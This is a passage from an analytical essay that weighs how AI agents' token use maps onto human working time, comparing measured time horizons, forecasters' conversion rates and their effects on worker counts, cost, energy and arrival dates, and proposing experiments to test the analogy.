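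Two selection effects could bias the fitted exponent in opposite directions. The data exclude long tasks that no agent solved, and the long tasks that remain are probably the ones that suit agents best. This would make long tasks appear to need too few tokens and lower the exponent. But short tasks have many successful runs to choose from, and the lowest token count among a hundred runs will usually be smaller than the lowest among three. This would make short tasks appear to need fewer tokens relative to long ones and raise the exponent. The size of each effect is unknown.

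### Why a clear trend can predict single tasks badly

The number of tokens a model uses can follow a power law in human time over a wide range of tasks, yet be only weakly related to human time among tasks of similar length. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 repairs to real software in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* Experts had already estimated whether each repair would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer.

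Repairs that experts expected to take longer tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32. About 7% of repairs in the shortest group used more tokens than the average repair in the longest group, and about 11% of repairs in the longest group used fewer than the average repair in the shortest group.

The narrow range of human times probably explains part of the contrast with AISI's result. Suppose tokens rise in proportion to human time, but any one task may use anywhere from one-fifth of the trend value to five times it. The trend rises 2,400-fold between a one-minute task and a 40-hour one, so the scatter hardly matters. It rises only 12-fold between a ten-minute task and a two-hour one, so a ten-minute task at the top of its range could use about twice as many tokens as a two-hour task at the bottom of its range. The power law may therefore be useful for choosing a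 token budget for a large group of tasks, but a poor way to estimate the tokens for one of them.

Repeated runs of the same task are more consistent. In Bai and colleagues' data, the longest of an agent's four runs on a repair used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, although some runs differed by a factor of 30. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues likewise find that the number of tokens needed for success on a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. For a given model, then, many tasks have a roughly typical token count, but human time predicts it only loosely.

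The models did not predict their own token use well either. When Bai and colleagues asked them to estimate it before starting, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low.

### What a larger budget does to the horizon

Human time and tokens can also be compared by raising a model's token budget and seeing how much longer the tasks are that it can complete. AISI did this for 80% horizons on its hacking exercises. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore bought seven times the length. If horizon grows as a power of budget, the exponent is

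log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65.

For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

The exponent of 0.65 describes how the horizon grows with tokens, while AISI's 0.7 to 1.0 describes how tokens grow with human time. Inverting 0.65 to allow a comparison shows that the tokens needed to reach a given horizon grew with about the 1.5th power of its length. If the fewest-token trend were the only constraint, a 20-fold increase in budget would lengthen the horizon between 20-fold (for an exponent of 1) and 72-fold (for 0.7). The frontier horizon would then have risen from 2 hours to at least 40, but it reached only 14.

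They can differ mainly because the fewest-token trend counts only tasks that some agent solved, while a horizon also counts failures. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task, 10 million for a ten-hour task and 100 million for a hundred-hour task, when it can solve them at all. It can solve 95% of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the ten-hour tasks and 40% of the hundred-hour tasks, even with a larger budget. The tokens used on solved tasks will rise in exact proportion to human time, but the model's 80% horizon won't go past ten hours, even with a billion tokens per task.

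The number of tokens also depends on how reliably the model must succeed. The fewest-token trend needs only one low-token success by any agent, perhaps a lucky one, whereas an 80% horizon requires the same model to succeed on most attempts. A token budget large enough for the luckiest run will be too small for many others.

Redwood Research expected a curve of this general shape. It used invented data to illustrate how a model's costs might at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, much as a person's wages do. Beyond some length, the model begins to struggle, and the same increase in horizon costs far more. Redwood suggests that on some easily checked tasks, doubling the horizon might take eight times the compute, which is an exponent of one third. AISI's 0.65 lies between that figure and the exponent of 1 in the proportional stage, as we would expect if the 20-fold increase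 in budget covered part of both stages. But two budgets are too few to locate the point where one stage gives way to the other.

The relationship also changes between model generations. Among models released over the past year, AISI's fitted frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so an exponent estimated on one generation may not hold for the next.

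A published horizon can therefore be compared with tokens only if the budget is also reported. METR describes its measure as comparing the human time needed to reach a reference score with an agent's result at one fixed level of spending. It has aimed to set its token limits high enough for success rates to level off. An agent may finish most tasks using a small part of a high limit, so dividing the limit by the horizon could overstate the number of tokens used per hour of human work.

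### Human minutes with no chain of thought

For short tasks, a model may need no reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, GPT-6 Astra can solve 50% of the time without writing a chain of thought. The prompt told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and the model used no hidden reasoning tokens.

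The best guess for the 50% horizon was 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. AISI separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. A person would spend those minutes thinking, while the model made a single pass through its layers for each token it produced.

The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers dealt with a shortage of hard tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, so the fitted curve barely fell as tasks got longer. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9 minutes.

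There is some reason to add imaginary failures, since it would be surprising if the model could do a day's work in one pass. But the result then depends on an assumption about tasks nobody ran. It also depends heavily on how much reliability is required. With the same ten imaginary benchmarks, the 80% horizon was only about a minute and a half.

The 50% horizon also varied by kind of task. Among the benchmarks with usable estimates, it ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting misbehaviour in a record of an agent's actions. Solving a KenKen grid takes many steps that depend on one another, which are hard to fit into one pass through a network of fixed depth. A person checking the agent's record may spend much of their time reading, which a transformer does in parallel.

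These problems take zero reasoning tokens per human minute, however long they take a person, so a power law fitted to longer tasks can't extend down to them. A newer model could also use fewer tokens on a longer task if it did more of the work between written steps, like the deeper networks in the rotation experiments.

The minimum number of tokens depends on the form of the answer. As Redwood Research points out, a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token, but an agent has to write a program to deliver it. Two tasks that each take a person a week could have minimum token counts that differ by a factor of thousands.

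### Projects that would take a person weeks

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, extends the comparison to whole programs. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. The new version must match the original's output on a set of tests, some of which the agent has never seen. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to tools for biology and cryptography.

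One of them, gotree, is a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. It cost about $3 to $25 to do what would take a person an eight-hour day. Almost all of the uncertainty in these figures comes from the estimate of how long a person would need.

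The run also shows that actual token use can far exceed the minimum. At ten tokens a line, 16,000 lines of code come to about 160,000 tokens, and someone who already knew exactly what to write would need little more. The standard MirrorCode experiments allowed up to 1 billion tokens per attempt on most programs, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion. Most of the tokens in a long run go into reading, testing and correcting, and agents differ in how much of this they need.

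Running time is an even less stable measure here. An agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. This run took about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much.

Memorisation could have let the agents use fewer tokens than they would need on new programs. The original programs are open-source, so models have probably seen the code during training, while the imagined engineer has not. Epoch AI found that agents succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the results as a whole, but it could still have reduced the token count on particular programs.

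### From 10 million to 100 million tokens a day

The figures above can all be converted to tokens per eight-hour day of human work. The last row is based on AISI's report that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a MirrorCode project that would have taken an engineer weeks. Here, "weeks" is counted as four weeks.

| Basis | Tokens | Human time | Tokens per human workday |
|---|---|---|---|
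| Frontier 80% horizon, small budget | 2.5 million | 2 hours | 10 million |
| Frontier 80% horizon, large budget | 50 million | 14 hours | 29 million |
| One recent model's 80% horizon, small budget | 2.5 million | 40 minutes | 30 million |
| The same model's horizon, large budget | 50 million | 4 hours | 100 million |
| The Last Ones, smallest sufficient budget | 30 million | 20 hours | 12 million |
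| A large MirrorCode project | 1 billion | 4 weeks | 50 million |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, even though every row concerns software or hacking. They are also closer to upper limits than to averages, because most rows are based on the budget an agent was allowed rather than the amount it used. A measured average for a day of ordinary office work could be well outside this range.

Token use varies by model even on identical tasks. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per repair, on average, than GPT-5. The eight models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 repairs they all solved as on the 100 that none solved, so the extra tokens can't all have come from attempting harder work. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions were on files they had already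 handled.

Models also differ in how many extra tokens they use when they fail. On the repairs that no model solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on those that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Including failed attempts in the rate would therefore penalise Kimi-K2 more than GPT-5, even if both failed equally often.

### How the count changes the exponent

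How the rate changes as tasks get longer can depend on which tokens are counted. Bai and colleagues found that agents' software repairs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code, mostly because an agent receives the growing record of its work again at every step.

Suppose an agent takes one step for every minute that a task would take a person, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. If the software keeps the whole record, an agent on an eight-hour task rereads far more per step than one on a one-hour task. Suppose the software instead replaces the record with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens. Leaving aside the cost of making the summaries, the totals would be:

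| What the count includes | One-hour task | Eight-hour task | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only newly added tokens | 60,000 | 480,000 | 1.0 |
| All tokens, with the full record | 1.8 million | 115 million | 2.0 |
| All tokens, with summaries | 1.8 million | 33 million | 1.4 |

The agent does the same work in every row. Counting only new tokens gives a constant 60,000 per human hour. Counting all tokens gives 1.8 million per hour on the short task and either 14 million or 4 million on the long one, depending on how the software manages the record.

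Rereading could therefore produce some of the steepness in AISI's rounded figures without any change in how hard an agent has to think. It could also produce different exponents in two studies of the same agent. The budgets McFadyen and colleagues set include this rereading, so a rate taken from their experiments would greatly overstate how much text an agent writes in place of an hour of human work.

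## Forecasts that convert tokens into human time, and what they lose if the conversion fails

Forecasters began converting tokens into hours of human work when the best models could handle only tasks that take people a few minutes. Nobody could yet measure how many tokens an hour-long task needs, so forecasters started from the speed of human thought. They assumed that a model does a minute of human work when it writes as much as a person thinks in a minute. They then estimated how many AI workers a company could run by dividing the tokens it can produce per minute by the number a person thinks per minute.

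### Rates taken from the speed of thought

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt converted tokens into human time to forecast the abilities of GPT2030, a hypothetical model from 2030. People speak about 160 words a minute, read about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. Steinhardt adopted a published estimate that people think at 380 words a minute, close to the speeds for reading and listening. That is about 500 tokens a minute, at four tokens for every three words.

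The figure of 380 words a minute is for condensed thought. The same research found that people think in flashes of words, which would come to about 4,200 words a minute if expanded into full sentences. Models often write their chains of thought in more or less full sentences, so the higher figure may be the fairer match. It would make an hour of thought 336,000 tokens instead of 30,000.

Steinhardt first applied the lower rate to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The computation used to train it could have produced about 900 billion tokens, which at 500 a minute is 3,400 years of thinking without sleep. Scaling this up to the training runs expected by 2030, Steinhardt forecast that the developer of GPT2030 would have enough computing power for 1.8 million such years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the model ran at five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's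 thinking in 2.4 months.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner roughly guessed that a person's internal monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, with a 40-hour week, hundreds of tokens equal a few minutes of work, thousands equal half an hour, tens of thousands half a workday, hundreds of thousands a week and millions several months. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently. A model that could use millions would therefore be like a person with months for a problem instead of minutes, and would be far more capable even if its intelligence per token were the same.

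Aschenbrenner used the same rate to forecast 100 million automated AI researchers by about 2027. He expected tens of millions of chips to be available for running models, at about $1 an hour each. When he made the forecast, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. At 6,000 tokens per human hour, that equals about 170 million people working day and night. He rounded this to 200 million, then halved it to leave chips free for experiments.

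AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes a company running 200,000 copies of a coding model at 30 times human thinking speed. It equates them with 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but it also has about eight copies working behind each superhuman coder, which would give 25,000. The human speed behind these numbers comes from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second. This implies that a person thinks 10 words a second, which is about 13 tokens a second or 48,000 an hour. At three tokens to every two words, a ratio that Steinhardt thought might be more realistic, the rate would be 15 tokens a second, or 54,000 an hour.

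*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, uses two more rates. It estimates that early reasoning models could think for about an hour, assuming that a person could produce 10,000 tokens in that time. For a more recent result, it uses 300 tokens a minute, or 18,000 an hour. OpenAI had said that its models produced over 100 billion tokens while solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and the article converts this into more than 1,000 years of human thinking.

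Even at a fixed rate, the conversion depends on what counts as a year. At 300 tokens a minute, 100 billion tokens are about 630 years of nonstop thinking, or about 2,800 working years of 2,000 hours each.

### A rate taken from completed tasks

By October 2025, agents could complete tasks that take people an hour, and Epoch AI used both kinds of rate to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It first estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. It estimated that OpenAI's chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, depending on the model's size and how fully the chips were used. It also estimated usage at 20 trillion tokens a day, based on about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from other software. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

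At Steinhardt's figure for the speed of human thought, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. Epoch AI then adjusted this estimate because a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's hour-long tasks, or 0.8 to 8 million per workday, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

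Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It kept the first method because software tasks may not be typical. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than you would expect from the time a person spends thinking.

Applying every forecaster's rate to the same 19 trillion tokens a day gives these results:

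| Rate | Tokens per human hour | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 | 396 million |
| 80,000 Hours, lower rate | 10,000 | 238 million |
| 80,000 Hours, higher rate | 18,000 | 132 million |
| Steinhardt, also the first method of Epoch AI | 30,000 | 79 million |
| Dean, 10 words a second | 48,000 | 49 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 100,000 | 24 million |
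| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 1 million | 2.4 million |

The largest workforce is about 170 times the smallest, although every row uses the same supply of tokens. The five rates based on thought differ by a factor of eight. The rest of the gap appears only when the rate is based on the tokens a model used to finish a job.

The definition of a worker changes the count by another factor of three. Each worker in the table does eight hours every day, while Aschenbrenner's researchers work all 24. His definition would reduce the first row to 132 million.

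The thousand years of mathematics also shrink. At 1 million tokens an hour, 100 billion tokens are 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, which would be one mathematician's career or a year's work for a large department.

### How much of the gap is rereading

Forecasts based on the speed of human thought count only new words. AISI's estimate that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens counts all tokens, including those the agent rereads. Comparing that total with a person's internal monologue makes the agent look far less efficient than it is.

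The imaginary agent from the discussion of token counts processes 60,000 new tokens in an hour-long task, ten times Aschenbrenner's 6,000. Rereading raises the total to 1.8 million, another factor of 30. On a logarithmic scale, rereading accounts for about 60% of the full 300-fold gap.

Over an eight-hour day, the same agent adds 480,000 tokens to its record but processes 33 million, even with summaries of that record. Dividing Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens by the first number gives 40 million workers, and dividing by the second gives about 580,000. The second result is far too low because the 19 trillion counts only tokens that models generate, while the 33 million counts all the tokens the agent processes.

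Leaving out rereading altogether would also be a mistake, because the chips have to process the long record every time the model writes. The longer the text, the less output the chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the text in each request.

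That is a 40-fold range. At the low end, the world could produce 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 90 million agents that each add 480,000 tokens. At the high end, it could support 3.6 billion agents, but only if a day's work never required a long record. An agent on a long project is much nearer the low end. A careful estimate would count only new tokens, both in the supply and in each agent's use, and would base the supply on requests as long as the agent's actual record.

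### Forecasts that use human task time instead

AI 2027 uses the speed of thought to decide how many copies of a model a company can run and how fast, but its forecast of when a superhuman coder will exist rests mainly on METR's time horizons. It cites these horizons doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 models would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people years. The forecast combines this trend with estimates of how METR's tasks differ from real work.

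In July 2025 they moved the forecast's median a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The original curve now looks much too steep. According to 80,000 Hours, models in September 2026 could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. To reach 2,000 hours, a working year, by March 2027, that task length would have to double more than nine times in six months, or about once every 20 days.

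80,000 Hours makes its own extrapolation from the same data and expects month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings from three hours. At four months per doubling, that takes until August 2028. The calculation uses no token counts, so it would still hold if no conversion rate between tokens and hours existed. It depends on the trend continuing and on the human times METR assigns to its tasks, which are least reliable for the longest tasks.

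Tokens still affect such forecasts because the measured speed of progress depends partly on the token limit evaluators set. AISI had estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking exercises doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found that with 50 million tokens, the fitted trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

A 60% steeper slope would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. If the same adjustment applied to the extrapolation by 80,000 Hours, models would manage month-long tasks around the end of 2027 instead of August 2028. The adjustment may not apply, since AISI measured the steeper slope on short hacking exercises and METR already tries to set limits high enough for success to level off. But a low token budget can make a forecast too cautious, rather than too bold, because it cuts off the longest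 tasks first and holds back the newest models most.

### What happens to speed, cost and energy

The worker counts depend mostly on the conversion claim. Without a stable rate, 19 trillion tokens might equal the work of hundreds of millions of translators or 2 million programmers, and no single number of workers describes both. Estimates of speed, cost and energy use depend on the same rate. The table below applies four rates to three questions: how fast a model writing 230 tokens a second would work compared with a person, what the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at $10 per million tokens, and how much power it would take to match a billion people each working eight hours every day.

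| Tokens per human hour | Speed compared with a person | Cost of an hour's work | Power for a billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 138 times | $0.06 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| 30,000 | 28 times | $0.30 | 4.5 gigawatts |
| 48,000 | 17 times | $0.48 | 7.3 gigawatts |
| 1 million | 0.8 times | $10 | 152 gigawatts |

Dean projected the speed of 230 tokens a second for early 2027 and described it as around 20 times human thinking speed. If an hour's work took a million newly written tokens, a model running at that speed would be slightly slower than a person, before counting time spent waiting for tools. If most of the million were reread, the model would be much faster than that, because it can read tokens in parallel. Speed is therefore the result that depends most on separating newly written tokens from reread ones.

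The conclusion about cost is more robust. Epoch AI compares $1 to $10 for GPT-5 with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time. At the same price per token, the saving would disappear only if an hour's work took 5 to 10 million tokens. Agents do sometimes use that many, but much of the total is stored text, for which OpenAI charges less. The reconstruction of gotree in MirrorCode also supports the conclusion, since it cost $3 to $25 for each day of an engineer's work.

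This comparison leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. If a model succeeds half the time, and a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt, an hour of finished work takes two attempts and 20 minutes of checking on average. At $10 an attempt and $75 an hour for the checker, the cost is $45 instead of $10. That is still cheaper than the engineer, but more of the money now goes to the checker ($25) than to tokens ($20).

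Epoch AI's and Dean's figures also allow an estimate of energy use per token. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, according to Epoch AI. Dean puts the power for each, including its share of the data centre, at 750 watts in 2025. Together they would draw 360 megawatts. At 19 trillion tokens a day, that is about 0.45 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

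At the lower rates in the table, a billion digital workers would need only a small part of the 62 gigawatts that Dean projects for all the world's AI data centres in 2027. At the highest rate, they would need two and a half times that total. Whether electricity limits the use of AI for ordinary work thus depends on the token rate, for which forecasters have assumed values from 6,000 to 1 million. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed in every row, while larger models would increase it.

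Conversion rates measured in 2025 may already be too high, and forecasters who keep using them could soon undercount AI workers. McFadyen and colleagues found that a year of progress cut output tokens by about 60% on hacking exercises and 22% on software repairs. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for producing tokens more than triples each year. If capacity tripled, a 60% saving in tokens would multiply the number of workers by 7.5 in a year, and a 22% saving would multiply it by 3.8.

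### What rests on the other three claims

A worker count could still be accurate if the ordering claim failed. Even if some long human tasks took models few tokens and some short ones took many, the errors might cancel out over a whole economy's work. Aschenbrenner's scale from minutes to months would fail, because a million tokens would no longer indicate a month-long project. A company also couldn't estimate the cost of a particular job from the hours a person needs for it. Arrival dates taken from time horizons would be unaffected, since they require human time to predict whether a model succeeds, not how many tokens it uses.

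The returns claim matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument that GPT-4 had a large "overhang" of unused ability. He reasoned that people achieve much more in months than in minutes, so models would achieve much more once they could use millions of tokens. If a model's results level off sooner than a person's, the extra tokens would help the model less than the extra months would help the person. A company could still have the equivalent of 100 million workers for short tasks, but it would have far fewer for projects that need a long effort and would automate those projects later.

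The same problem affects adding copies. A hundred workers who each try the same thing do not produce a hundred times as much research. AI 2027 allows for this. Its 50,000 superhuman coders speed up the company's algorithmic progress by only a factor of four, because experiments take computing power and coding is only part of research. Because better algorithms account for about half of total progress, AI 2027 forecasts that overall progress will roughly double. Halving the number of coders would probably change this result by much less than half.

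If the reach claim fails, a model cannot do some tasks with any number of tokens. Those tasks have no conversion rate, and owning more chips does not give a company more workers for them. Epoch AI says that its figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that models can already do, and that OpenAI could not use those workers to fill 7 million jobs. In AI 2027, the company keeps its human engineers at first because the model lacks "research taste", a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

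Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall gain in productivity. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an engineer who spends half the working week on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as productive, the week's work takes 55% of the time it used to, so the engineer's overall productivity rises only 1.8-fold. More tokens would barely help, because even if coding were instant, the other half of the week's work would take as long as before.

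If the reach claim is false, arrival dates would therefore change more than if any conversion rate is wrong. If full automation needs an ability that no current model has, the date depends on when training provides it. 80,000 Hours thinks the strongest case against very rapid progress is that models might become superhuman at well-defined work yet stay poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. It replies that models are also improving at messier tasks, from a lower starting point.

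### Whether gains from longer thinking lengthen timelines

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord made a different argument about arrival dates. He accepts that models do better when they write more, but argues that these gains are expensive and should lead people to expect slower progress overall.

He starts with the chart that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much inference compute raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is four tenfold increases instead of the two required with inference compute.

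Ord also looked at what reinforcement learning had improved. In one comparison of a reasoning model with the model it came from, part of the gain appeared without longer answers, but a much larger part came from the ability to use chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the longer chain every time the model answers. If training costs rise by 1% and each answer costs 30 times as much, most of the cost of the improvement comes from running the model.

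Reinforcement learning had been good value because developers started with almost none of it. Ord estimated that they had already increased it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once it made up a large share of that cost, another tenfold increase would multiply the total several times over. He thought growth in ordinary training had stalled as well. That left longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into ability, and in his view longer thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

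In comparing chain-of-thought with human thinking time, Aschenbrenner treats more time as a route to much greater ability, while Ord treats it as a recurring expense. Both need the returns claim to be roughly true, but they disagree about how the benefits compare with the cost.

Several lines of evidence count against Ord's conclusion about timelines, although their authors did not write them as replies to him:

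- **Training on the results of long thinking.** A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers, and train a new model to reach them quickly. 80,000 Hours and AI 2027 both describe this loop, which has worked for board games. The developer then pays for the long thinking once, and users of the new model don't have to repeat it.
- **Progress at a fixed budget.** The horizon on AISI's hacking exercises doubled every 4.7 months with the limit held at 2.5 million tokens. Newer models were therefore getting better without being allowed more tokens, though each token may have cost more to produce.
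- **Falling costs.** According to 80,000 Hours, the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls tenfold every two years, and the same advances usually make models cheaper to run. If running costs fell as fast, a result that needed 100 times the normal spending would reach the normal price in four years.
- **Larger base models.** 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a larger round of initial training. Growth of this kind had slowed but had not stopped bringing gains.

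Events since October 2025 also make a slowdown harder to see. The 80,000 Hours article cites its writer's August 2025 forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and reports that they had nearly solved the benchmark by September. But the article also supports part of Ord's case. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

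Paying for more thinking can even make some abilities available earlier. 80,000 Hours suggests that a buyer might pay $100,000 in 2026 for an answer that will cost $1 in 2028. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but a company might for an important step in AI research. Ord's argument is therefore stronger about when most people can afford an ability than about when it first appears.

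The size of this effect depends on how much extra thinking it takes to match a given increase in training, and estimates differ. Aschenbrenner assumes, based on results from the board game Hex, that about 16 times the inference compute is equivalent to ten times the training compute. Ord's figure is about 32 times, and the example from 80,000 Hours implies about 46. To match a hundredfold increase in training, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, the three estimates imply 250, 1,000 and 2,150 times as much thinking.

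### Whether a rough rate is good enough

Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection that 100 tokens a minute is a guess. He replied that the exact numbers matter little because the calculation is only meant to show that a huge automated workforce is plausible. Compute and model use grow by factors of ten, so a severalfold error moves the answer only slightly on a logarithmic scale.

This defence works well for conclusions that depend only weakly on the number of workers. Aschenbrenner suggests that a million-fold increase in research effort might make progress ten times as fast. If speed grows as a power of effort, the exponent is one sixth. Cutting the workforce by a factor of 170, the whole range of the table above, would then still leave progress a little over four times as fast as before the increase.

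An error that looks small on a logarithmic chart can still be serious for budgets and energy planning, because spending and electricity use grow in direct proportion to the number of tokens. If a company budgeted $1 million for a year of automated work and needed 170 times as many tokens as forecast, it would have to spend $170 million.

For arrival dates, the defence depends on how fast the supply of tokens grows. If the supply triples each year, a tenfold error in the conversion rate shifts the date when there are enough tokens to run a given workforce by about two years, and a 170-fold error shifts it by almost five. 80,000 Hours expects chip production to become a bottleneck around 2030, and thinks computing power for AI might then grow by only about 50% a year. At that pace, a tenfold error would shift the date by nearly six years.

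## How to test the analogy

A tenfold error in the conversion rate can shift a forecast by years, and the existing data cannot rule out an error that large. In better experiments, researchers would give people and models the same problems and decide in advance which results would count against each claim.

### Ordering: problems that look equally hard

A model that writes more whenever a problem looks hard can match human response times without adjusting its effort as it works. To rule this out, researchers need problems that look alike but take very different amounts of work. For example, a program could generate puzzles that each give eight clues about where six people sit in a row, have about the same number of words and ask for a one-word answer. In one puzzle, the clues settle the seats one after another, while in another they leave so many possibilities open that the solver has to try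 and reject a dozen arrangements.

Arthur's problems about everyday stories had the same aim, but they came from a published test set, so models may have seen them in training. Newly generated puzzles avoid this. Each model should also attempt each puzzle about 20 times, because Arthur found that the correlation with human times became stable only after 8 to 19 attempts per problem, depending on the model.

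If the ordering claim is true, the puzzles that take people longest will take models the most tokens, even among puzzles that look the same. A correlation near zero would count against it, especially if the same model showed a clear correlation on ordinary problems. With 400 puzzles, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.48, which is narrow enough to distinguish a moderate correlation from none.

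A sharper test would use puzzles that look harder or easier than they are. Some would have many clues but a direct solution, and others would have few clues but need a lot of trial and error. If people take longer on the short, difficult puzzles and a model writes more on the long, easy ones, the model is responding to how the puzzle looks.

The main confound is that a model may be unable to solve the hardest puzzles. Its token counts on those puzzles then measure how long it searches before it stops, not how much work a solution takes. Researchers should therefore also report the correlation for just the puzzles that both people and the model usually solve.

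### Returns: the deadline method

Researchers can test the returns claim with the deadline method from psychology. A person answers a block of similar questions under one time limit, and a tone or message signals when an answer is too late. They then do another block with a different limit.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) recommends measuring how long people take without a limit, then choosing deadlines that cover slightly more than that range. People guess if a deadline is very short, and a very long one has no effect. Three deadlines are enough to fit a curve, though many studies use five to eight. The deadlines should come in random order, or improvement from practice will look like an effect of time.

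In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, for example, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a deadline, they took a median of 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. With a heavy penalty for answering after 1.4 seconds, the median fell to 0.70 seconds and accuracy to 77.8%. About 39% of answers took longer than 1.4 seconds without the deadline, but almost none did with it. The deadline changed how long people took, so the researchers could attribute the fall in accuracy to it.

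Psychologists often fit such results with a standard curve, which Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, write as

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here d′ measures how well someone tells the possible answers apart, with 0 for guessing. The person starts to do better than guessing at time δ, improves at a rate set by β, and approaches a ceiling of λ. Heitz describes an experiment in which people with high and low working memory had similar starting points and ceilings on the harder questions, but those with high working memory improved faster. Testing them at a single deadline would have shown only that one group scored higher.

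The same three numbers can describe a model, with tokens in place of time. The model's curve is a stretched copy of the human one only if both have the same ceiling λ and the same product βδ. This product has no units, so researchers can compare it without knowing how many tokens equal a minute. If people start to beat guessing after 2 minutes and their β is 0.1 per minute, the product is 0.2. A model that starts to beat guessing after 1,000 tokens, with a β of 0.0002 per token, also has a product of 0.2, and 500 tokens equal a minute all along the curve. If the model's β were 0.001 per token, the product would be 1, and no fixed number of tokens per minute would make the curves match.

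Ivanoff and colleagues repeat the psychologist Wickelgren's warning that nobody knows the correct form of this curve for any mental process. Researchers should therefore also compare the scores directly, particularly on tasks that take hours.

### Making time limits and token caps comparable

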